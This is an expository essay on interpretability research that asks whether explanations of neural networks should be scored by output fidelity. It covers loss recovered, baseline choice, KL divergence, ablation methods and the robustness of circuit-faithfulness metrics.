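# Should an explanation of a neural network be judged by how well it predicts the network's outputs?

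## The question and the ideas it needs

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training process, but they don't write the procedure it follows. That procedure comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, so a network may work very well without anyone knowing how. Researchers who think they have worked out part of a network need a way to check their explanation. One common check is to replace that part with the explanation, run the network, and measure how much worse the outputs become. Researchers disagree about how much a good result on this test is worth, and two very small programs are enough to show why.

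Two programs can sort the same list of numbers in different ways. One program uses bubble sort. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as comparing the first two items, swapping them if the left one is larger, doing the same with the second and third items and so on to the end of the list, and repeating the whole pass until nothing needs swapping. The other program uses selection sort, which finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to the front, and repeats this with the remaining numbers. Both turn 4, 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose someone reads only the bubble sort code and writes a correct account of it. That account also predicts the selection sort program's output on every list, which raises the question of whether it explains that program too.

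An account of bubble sort correctly predicts the outputs of a program that runs selection sort, which is enough if only outputs matter, but it misdescribes the steps that produce them. After one pass over the list 3, 4, 1, 2, bubble sort has reached 3, 1, 2, 4, with the largest number in its final place, while selection sort has reached 1, 4, 3, 2, with the smallest in its final place. Given a thousand numbers already in order, bubble sort makes 999 comparisons, finds nothing to swap and stops, while selection sort makes 499,500. Anyone who used the bubble sort account to work out why the selection sort program is slow, or what an interruption would do to it, would get the wrong answer.

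Computer scientists call two programs functionally equivalent when they give the same output for every input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence, because infinitely many algorithms are functionally equivalent to any given one. At the other extreme, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) discusses a relation that requires the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states, but says this seems too strict for many purposes. A good explanation should presumably meet a standard somewhere between these two, but it isn't obvious where.

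Philosophers of mind ran into the same problem when they asked which program the brain runs. In 1984 Owen Flanagan imagined a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer guesses the rule (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, which correctly predicts 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. The programmer then reveals that the machine's rule ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. Flanagan was still willing to count the observer's rule as a genuine explanation. Buller disagreed in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, because the two rules take the machine through different intermediate states. As hypotheses about the machine, they cannot both be true, and no number of observed outputs could settle which one is.

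Buller thinks we can't just pick the simpler rule, and cites a 1966 memory experiment by Sternberg. People who had just seen a short list of digits took equally long to recognise a digit wherever it had stood in the list, as if they searched to the end even after finding it. If brains use wasteful procedures, simplicity is a poor guide to which procedure they use, and the same worry applies to trained networks. Flanagan and Buller disagree mostly because they want explanations for different purposes. Flanagan's tolerance does no harm if one cares only about outputs, but it is a serious problem if one's question depends on the states in between.

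### What a language model computes

Most of the networks discussed here are language models. A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns only a probability for each token that could come next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model from the system around it, which picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again and may call other tools. When researchers ask whether a language model's outputs have changed, they usually mean the probabilities rather than a finished reply.

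Between input and output, the numbers for each token pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the network computes at an internal point while it processes an input are its activations. They differ from input to input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each part adds its result to a running total, the residual stream:

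residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

This addition makes it convenient to test an explanation, because a researcher can replace one term and then run the rest of the network.

Loss is the average penalty for a network's predictions. For language models, it is the cross-entropy on the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p, measured in nats. The penalty is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1.

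An average also has to be taken over some population of inputs. The data distribution describes which inputs occur in that population and how often. The choice of distribution can change how well an explanation predicts. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged predicts every output of bubble sort if the lists are already in order. A claim that an explanation predicts a network's outputs is therefore always relative to a set of inputs, even when that set isn't stated.

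### What researchers offer as an explanation

A full record of the arithmetic that a network performs on one input is always available as a complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it is nearly useless because it is as long and opaque as the computation itself. The explanations that researchers offer leave out or rewrite parts of the computation, and they take several forms.

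Some explanations are lists of components. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher who proposes it, carries out a given task. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect questions that exercise one capability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of attention heads or MLPs that is sufficient for it. They count the search a success if the circuit alone recovers the model's performance on those questions. Many researchers therefore include a test of outputs in what they mean by finding a circuit.

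Other explanations are sets of features. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons, where each pattern corresponds to one concept. They call these patterns features. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Standard training penalises an SAE for the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, and for the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

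An SAE approximately reconstructs its input using a few features. A transcoder also uses a few features, but it takes an MLP's input and has to produce that MLP's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) therefore calls it a "true functional substitute" for the original MLP. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does in a network that handles both images and text, produces a replacement model, which is a copy of the network with some parts exchanged for simpler, more readable ones.

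An explanation can also be an algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that solved modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Someone who guessed that the network used ordinary carrying, as a person might, could have predicted every correct answer and been wrong about the method, so the sorting puzzle also arises with real networks.

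The last form of explanation is a sentence in ordinary language, such as the claim that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Circuits, features and replacement models come mostly from the first step, and algorithms and sentences come mostly from the second. The dispute over outputs is about the third, and it differs somewhat between forms of explanation because one can run a replacement model but not a sentence.

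### Four standards

| Standard | The question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Output fidelity | How closely do the outputs stay the same when the explanation replaces the part of the network it explains? |
| Causal faithfulness | Do the steps in the explanation agree with the steps by which the network produces its output? |
| Human understandability | Can a person follow the explanation and reason with it? |
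| Usefulness for detecting misbehaviour | Does the explanation help someone to catch harmful or deceptive conduct that they would otherwise miss? |

An explanation of selection sort that describes bubble sort is easy to follow and has perfect output fidelity, but it has no causal faithfulness. A full record of a network's arithmetic is faithful in every detail, but nobody can follow it.

Output fidelity is the easiest of the four to quantify. The most common score, loss recovered, expresses it as a share of the gap between the original loss and the loss under a chosen baseline.

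Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation causally faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's activations, on inputs from a stated distribution. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) works out how the two relate. Limiting the error in the network's final output guarantees only agreement in outputs. The paper's stricter condition applies to every component, and requires that what the component does can be rebuilt from its explanation to within a tolerance ε. If every rebuilt component is exactly right, the whole is right too, so this kind of faithfulness implies output fidelity. With a tolerance above zero, small errors in many components can add up, which weakens the guarantee. Output fidelity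 does not imply faithfulness, because an explanation can match the outputs through different internal steps, which makes it mechanistically unfaithful.

An explanation can match a network's activations without matching the causes of its behavior. Geiger and colleagues therefore examine how the network responds to interventions, in which a researcher sets an internal activation to a chosen value and observes the effect. In their view, a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network when interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects.

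Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for output fidelity and for several other scores, so two papers that call an explanation faithful may have measured different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that existing criteria rank explanations differently. Most of them average over many comparisons, while others measure the correlation between the responses an explanation predicts and the responses that occur.

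Understandability depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation varies with the concepts a person already has and with what they want to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing its behaviour requires much more precision. Understandability can also conflict with completeness and faithfulness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two typical failures: a tiny hand-labelled circuit that is readable but incomplete, and a huge automatically extracted graph that is faithful but unreadable.

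The most practical standard for an explanation is whether it helps detect misbehaviour. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the goals of the field. They also define understanding practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal. Prediction is central to that definition, but a person makes the predictions.

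### Two ways to predict an output

An explanation can predict a network's outputs by replacing part of the computation while the rest of the network runs as before. The researcher then compares the results with the original network's. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports such a test on FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text. The team replaced all 32 of the MLPs they were studying with transcoders at once, left attention unchanged, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images were not identical to the original model's, but the team judged them qualitatively the same and concluded that the transcoders' features were faithful enough for circuit analysis. This conclusion infers the same workings from the same outputs, which the sorting programs give reason to doubt. The team also measured how well each transcoder fits its own MLP. That is further evidence that the workings match, but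 it leaves open what happens inside each MLP.

An explanation can also predict outputs by helping an observer forecast them, without being run inside the network. This property is called simulatability. In many studies the observer is a person, but *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a version of the test in which a separate AI model receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the original system's decision.

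An explanation can easily pass one test and fail the other. A replacement model with hundreds of thousands of features might reproduce a network's outputs almost perfectly, yet no one could predict the network's next output by looking at it. The sentence "this program sorts lists" lets anyone predict the outputs of both sorting programs without error, but it doesn't describe a method.

An observer may predict a model's behaviour well without any explanation of it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict what the model would have done in altered circumstances. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. A high forecasting score therefore means little unless we know how well the same observer would have scored without the explanation.

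## How output fidelity is scored

To score an explanation, a researcher runs the network twice on the same text, once intact and once with the explanation substituted, and compares the predictions or the loss. With an SAE, the network runs as usual up to a chosen layer, the SAE reconstructs that layer's activations, and the remaining layers run on the reconstruction. Any change in the predictions therefore comes from what the SAE lost or distorted.

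The raw change is hard to interpret. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats and the loss with the SAE in place is 3. The probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token has then fallen from about 13.5% to 5%. That sounds bad, but it would sound better if almost any tampering with that layer did far more harm. Researchers therefore run the network a third time with the layer's activations destroyed, and use the resulting loss as a baseline:

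loss recovered = (baseline loss − substituted loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The usual way to destroy the activations is zero ablation, which sets them all to zero. Ablation in general means replacing an activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what depends on it. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, the SAE recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. If a milder baseline gives a loss of 7, the same SAE recovers (7 − 3) / (7 − 2) = 4/5, or 80%, even though it raises the loss from 2 to 3 in both cases.

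### Choosing the baseline

A zero-ablation loss of 13 is higher than the 10.8 a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. Zeroing the whole residual stream partway through a network erases everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Nearly every substitute scores well against such a poor baseline. GPT-2 would probably recover about 90% of the loss of the far more capable GPT-4, even though it is not a 90% complete explanation of GPT-4.

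OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows how large the distortion can be. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But they preferred to state the damage as lost training compute, based on how much compute it would take to train a language model as good as the damaged one. This was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the SAE lost 90% by this measure, compared with 1.8% by the first.

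The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Most of the compute goes into the last few tenths of a nat, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to losing much of that compute. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats represents a much larger loss of compute than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are 0.5 nats. By one rough estimate, the Pythia language model with 410 million parameters has a loss 0.3 nats higher than the one with 2.8 billion.

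Compute-equivalent loss has its own problems. To calculate it, a researcher needs a precise curve relating loss to compute, which requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way. Gao and colleagues had these for GPT-4, but most researchers who train SAEs don't have them for the model they study. A network with an SAE inserted also may not resemble a network that had less training, because the two could have equal losses but fail at different things.

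The baseline hardly matters for some purposes, such as ranking two SAEs that replace the same activations in the same network. Loss recovered is then just a rescaling of the loss, so the SAE with the lower loss has the higher score. But the percentage can mislead when it is read as the share of the network that an explanation covers, or when it is compared across different places in a network. Replacing an attention layer's output usually raises the loss a little, replacing an MLP's output raises it more, and replacing the residual stream raises it most.

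Another baseline shuffles the network's outputs, so that each input gets the output for some other input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) used it in *Causal scrubbing*, where they tested an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. They chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why a model makes its guesses, and someone with no idea why could do no better than to treat inputs and outputs as unrelated. They warned that the resulting percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and serves mainly as an arithmetic aid.

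One of the networks they tested, a small transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, shows why that warning matters. The network was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its outputs raised the loss to 4.30. Under the most detailed version of the team's explanation, the loss was 1.22, which the team reported as 72% of the loss recovered. (A later comment on the work also gives 80%, but 72% is the figure in the original results and matches the losses.) However, only 26% of the strings were balanced, so ignoring the string and always giving a 26% chance that it was balanced would produce a loss of 0.573 and recover 87% on the same scale.

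So a constant guess beats the explanation comfortably. The shuffled baseline is as high as 4.30 because the network is extremely confident. Shuffling gives the wrong verdict on 39% of strings, and each wrong verdict has a loss of about 11 nats. One of the researchers defended the explanation by arguing that the altered network keeps this confidence, and expected that simply rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. This is plausible, since the altered network still judged 82% of strings correctly, while answering "unbalanced" every time would get 74%. But a reader who saw only "72% recovered" would expect a much stronger result than eight percentage points over a fixed answer.

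### Average loss or the whole distribution

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so substituting an explanation can change the probabilities of all other tokens without changing the loss. Suppose a network gives 50% to "mat", 40% to "rug" and 10% to "floor", and the text continues with "mat". With an explanation substituted, it gives 50% to "mat", 10% to "rug" and 40% to "floor". The loss is 0.69 nats in both cases, so loss recovered is 100%.

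Many researchers therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares all the output probabilities. If p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the substitution, then

KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example it is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.42 nats. KL needs no correct answers, because it compares the altered network with the original one, mistakes included.

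The average rise in loss would equal the average KL if the next token were drawn from the original network's probabilities, but the two can differ where those probabilities are wrong. A substitute that corrects some of the network's mistakes lowers the loss there, which can offset damage elsewhere, but the corrections always raise the KL.

Chan and colleagues chose to compare average losses rather than require an explanation to account for all of a network's output. They argued that part of what a network does may be noise, and that a researcher who had to match the full distribution of its behaviour would have to explain the noise too. At the extreme, the researcher would have to explain an untrained network with random weights, which does nothing interesting but still produces a definite output for each input.

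Their argument is good if the aim is to explain why a network performs well. It is weaker if the aim is to understand the network's errors, because average loss can hide cases where the network is confidently wrong for a systematic reason, and safety researchers would want to know about those cases. KL is a reasonable compromise in practice because it gives little weight to tokens that the original network considered very unlikely, which is where much of the noise presumably sits. Researchers still need a baseline to determine how much KL to expect from harmless noise.

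### Accurate activations and accurate outputs

An SAE's errors can be compared with random ones. In 2024 Wes Gurnee took SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The KL divergence from the original output probabilities was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions, depending on the layer. This suggested that SAEs, whose training rewards closeness to the original activations, were still losing something especially important to the network's outputs.

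Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed Gurnee's result but questioned the comparison. Gurnee drew random errors equally from all directions. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so much of such an error may fall where the network is insensitive. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two other activations, either real or artificial with matching statistics, and moved the original activation in that direction by the size of the SAE's error. These errors were generally about as harmful as the SAE's, although this varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore no longer look pathological, but being about as harmful as realistic random errors of the same size does little to recommend the SAE.

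The episode also shows that distance in activation space is a poor guide to the effect on the output, since two errors of equal size can differ severalfold in the damage they do. Gao and colleagues found that this damage fell consistently with squared error when they varied only the size of the SAE and held the number of active features fixed. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. Reconstruction error therefore seems to be a fair guide only when comparing SAEs that share a recipe.

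Transcoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed too muddled to serve as units of explanation. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons again in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. At first, this reproduced the MLP's output poorly and did not preserve the network's predictions well. They then trained a single linear map to correct what the remaining neurons produced. With this correction, the network's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, as measured by KL, and the pattern held in other models.

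Yet the corrected neurons were still much worse than transcoders at reproducing the MLP's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added further terms to the correction, the reconstruction improved but the KL did not. They concluded that some of the structure that transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The KL results call for some caution, because they trained the linear map partly on KL. That helps to explain why the neurons did better on KL, but not why better reconstruction failed to improve it further.

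End-to-end SAEs take training on outputs much further, since they are trained to preserve the network's final probabilities instead of the activations at one layer. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs have low KL but high reconstruction error. They also report a worry that such an SAE might reach the right output by a different path through the network, so one variant adds a penalty for errors in the later layers. For researchers who want to explain a particular layer, a good score on the outputs therefore doesn't make up for a bad score on that layer.

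### What to put in place of the missing parts

To test a circuit, a researcher keeps its components and ablates everything else. If the outputs barely change, the researcher concludes that the circuit is enough for the task. The ablated components still have to pass some activations on to the rest of the network. Unlike an SAE, a circuit doesn't supply these replacement activations, so researchers have tried several ways of choosing them.

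| Ablation | What replaces the activation |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a set of inputs |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input that differs only in what matters for the task |
| Optimal | The single constant that does least harm to the outputs |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also give the rest of the network false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. If a component normally encodes that the subject of a sentence is Mary, resampling might make it encode that the subject is Tom, and the network may then do worse than if the component gave no information about the subject.

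Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson search for the best constant replacement by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. They prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Resampling, for example, amounts to trying many constants at random, and their average result cannot be better than the result of the best one.

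Li and Janson compared ablation methods on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which GPT-2 must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If they are right, most of the damage those three methods measure comes from spoofing.

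Chan and colleagues reject zero and mean ablation for three reasons. Both methods can produce activations that never occur in normal use. They can also raise or lower measured performance by accident, for instance if a module's average value pushes the network's estimates up on inputs where they are already too high. Finally, they remove variation that the network may depend on. To illustrate this last problem, Chan and colleagues imagine a network with a backup module that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Zero ablation of the main module activates the backup, so performance barely drops and the main module appears to do nothing. Resampling gives the network a wrong value without activating the backup, so performance falls.

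Li and Janson would presumably attribute much of that fall to spoofing, whereas Chan and colleagues take it as evidence that the network relies on the module. I think they differ mainly because they want to know different things. The network uses the main module but doesn't need it. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without a component, while resampling is better at revealing whether the network uses it. An account of how the network works should include the main module, so resampling seems the safer test of such an account, even though it exaggerates the size of the effect.

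*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models whose weights are mostly zero, used mean ablation and defended it against each objection. The team argued that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that even then they should hurt performance far more often than they help. Accidental effects, they argued, add noise but are unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They also checked that removing the circuit itself destroyed performance, to guard against hidden reliance on the ablated parts. They conceded that their circuits were "by no means maximally faithful", and that in early tests even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

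### How far a circuit's score can move

Ablation is only one of several choices that affect a circuit's score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every token or only at some. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

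Miller and colleagues then rescored the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. The score is based on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. It is the circuit's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong name, divided by the same difference in the full network. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, while resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every token. Miller and colleagues think that ablating single connections at specific tokens fits the original hypothesis best, but this gave a median well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

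The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full network's. For example, if the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, averaging first gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where a few single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a respectable average score while overshooting badly on some prompts and falling short on others.

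Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one. Their example is a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly, because its makers compiled a written program into its weights. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information one of its connections carries is the position of each token, which is the same for every input. A circuit can omit this connection under resampling, which preserves that information, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but only because the researchers ran them with resampling and compared the results with a circuit defined by zero ablation. When they used the same method for both, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

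Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, while mean ablation is appropriate if that is taken as given and the question is only how GPT-2 selects the name. This seems right, so a circuit's score is uninformative unless the paper also states the ablation method and the intended task.

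### Benchmarks since 2024

The main response has been to fix the choices in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a public benchmark in which every prompt comes with set counterfactual inputs. They score a circuit in much the same way as loss recovered:

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full network) − m(everything ablated))

Here m is the difference between the logit of the correct answer and the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input. They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The first is the area under the curve of f, which favours methods that find components that help performance. The second is the area between the curve and f = 1, which penalises a circuit for doing better than the network as well as for doing worse. The second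 is more suitable for explaining what a network does, because a circuit that outperforms its network has left something out.

Scoring every circuit with the same ablation also favours methods that use that ablation to find circuits. On the distance measure for indirect object identification in GPT-2, 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. A fast search method scored 0.03 when it used counterfactual ablation to find circuits, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also evaluate circuits with counterfactual ablation. The benchmark makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that counterfactual ablation is the right choice.

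Other researchers took up the approach quickly. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how models handle text and images, uses the formula and describes counterfactual ablation as standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition run on the benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Researchers still don't all score circuits the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL, along with accuracy under resampling, and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits scored better than every random set they were compared with, which is reassuring, but this is an easy test to pass. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six criteria because changing the ablation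 can reverse the ranking of methods.

Reversed rankings are more worrying than unstable percentages, since researchers mostly use these scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the scores lead to the wrong choice. They scored pairs of equal-sized circuits by KL, then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network. Among circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were ones where the circuit with the better KL score under resampling matched the full network less often.

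The type of ablation greatly affected how often the score was wrong. Geng and colleagues also made pairs by swapping components in and out of known circuits. On a task in which GPT-2 must complete a span of years with a later year, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits above the better one in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation errors, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. No type of ablation was the most reliable in every test. When the team compared the known circuit for indirect object identification with altered versions of it, mean ablation led to the wrong choice in 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation in only 3.9%.

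Some of these reversals are less serious than they sound. Geng and colleagues' standard for the better circuit is also a test of outputs under resampling, but it counts only the top answer, while KL takes in every probability. A small shift in probabilities can change the top answer when the decision is close, and a large shift can leave it unchanged when the decision is clear, so two sound measures of output fidelity will sometimes disagree. That cannot account for gaps of 25 points. Geng and colleagues attribute the gaps to the way ablation alters a circuit's surroundings. To test this, they restored some of the full network's own signals in 100 selected cases where the wrong preference had persisted, and the preference reversed in 96 of them. Automatic search methods use scores like these to decide which connections to keep, so a better search would not correct the error and might well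 find more circuits that score well because of it.

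## The case for output fidelity, and the accuracy and brevity it requires

Scores for output fidelity depend heavily on the baseline and the ablation, but researchers have a reasonable argument for continuing to use them, based on three premises. An explanation should be able to fail a test. If it leaves out anything important, performance will drop when the explanation replaces the original computation. And a numerical score lets researchers compare methods and improve them. All three premises are roughly right, but each supports less than it seems to.

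### An explanation that can fail

Many explanations of networks start with a researcher looking at examples and naming what they have in common. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue whose participants included Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, includes an exchange about a neuron that fires on French text. One participant cited it as a sign that language models have a structure people can understand. Another replied that the neuron might be doing something inexplicable, but only on French text. A model can contain several such neurons, and they are unlikely to all do the same job, so "French" is probably a rough description of each.

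Replacing a neuron's activation with the value its label predicts might show whether the neuron only detects French, which looking at more French text won't do. If it only detects French, the network should do about as well with one fixed value for French text and another for everything else. If the network does worse, the neuron's variation within French text probably carried information that the label missed.

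The same participants discussed induction heads, which are among the best-known findings in the field. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so a second "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely if "Harry Potter" came earlier. Researchers had found heads that behave this way on repeated random tokens in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and had traced the algorithm in the weights of small models. One participant guessed that replacing these heads with a few lines of Python that do strict induction would recover only 10 to 20% of the loss, compared with mean ablation of the heads. Another thought this fit their causal scrubbing results. The rest may come from variants of induction, such as matching a longer run of tokens before predicting the next one. Someone who knew only the name could easily assume that the heads do only strict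 induction, though nobody in the dialogue claimed this.

So it is useful to have a test that can show a plausible label is wrong. That is a reason to test explanations, but not specifically by their outputs, because interventions on the intermediate steps can also reveal a wrong label. A substitution also tests only what the researcher substitutes. A good score for a circuit supports the claim that its components are enough to reproduce the network's outputs, but the account of what each one does might still be wrong. The participants agreed that a small set of connected components is not an explanation until someone assigns a meaning to the components and the states between them, and that this meaning needs its own test.

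### How much of the performance is enough

One participant's best example of a component explained on ordinary text was an attention head in GPT-2 small. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had concluded that it does copy suppression, which means that when earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head makes that word less likely. When they restricted the head to behaviour of this general kind, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss. When they tested a more specific account by also restricting the information the head could use to decide where to attend, it kept only 30 to 40%.

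The drop from 77% for the looser account to 35% for the precise one is informative because inspection had suggested a better result. The participant believed that the team had looked at random cases where the head helped most and found almost nothing except variants of copy suppression. The drop also shows how vagueness can raise a score. The looser account leaves more of the head's own computation in place, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, and its higher score does not make it the better explanation.

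The cause of the missing 60 or 70% is less clear. One participant suspected that some of it comes from the test, because an ablation can change the overall scale of the activations, which later layers adjust for, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. A sceptical participant saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. They discussed removing the accidental damage by retraining the rest of the network around the explanation or fitting a linear map on top of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski's correction for sparse neurons is a fix of this kind. However, a trained correction can also supply information that the explanation lacks, and part of the resulting score is then due to the correction.

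A drop in performance is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. Finding no drop is weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, since an explanation can omit a rare behaviour with almost no effect on the average loss.

The participants in the dialogue mainly disagreed about how high the score has to be. Greenblatt proposed about 99% for large models, based on a rough calculation, because even GPT-2 scores well as a substitute for GPT-4. Suppose that predicting each token from its overall frequency gives a loss of 7 nats and a strong model has a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 90% of the difference gives a loss of 2.5, and one that recovers 98% gives 2.1. One participant estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but added that the figure needed checking. An explanation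 could then score 90% by accounting only for things that weaker models also do, which were not what people were worried about.

Another participant suggested scoring explanations by how much of the performance gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they cover. The reply was that this only rescales the same number, so one must still decide how much is enough. But rescaling makes the problem visible, because an explanation that recovers less performance than GPT-2 gets a negative score.

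Opponents of the 99% standard did not dispute the arithmetic. One of them called the comparison with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point", but argued that GPT-4 is better because it gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, not because it is slightly better at everything. An explanation might therefore cover some of those things while doing badly elsewhere. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* had found a similar pattern in much smaller models. The opponents also thought that models are probably a large pile of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, so reaching 99% would be an extraordinary achievement. In their view, explaining an important part of a behaviour, or the gist of it, may be enough to be useful.

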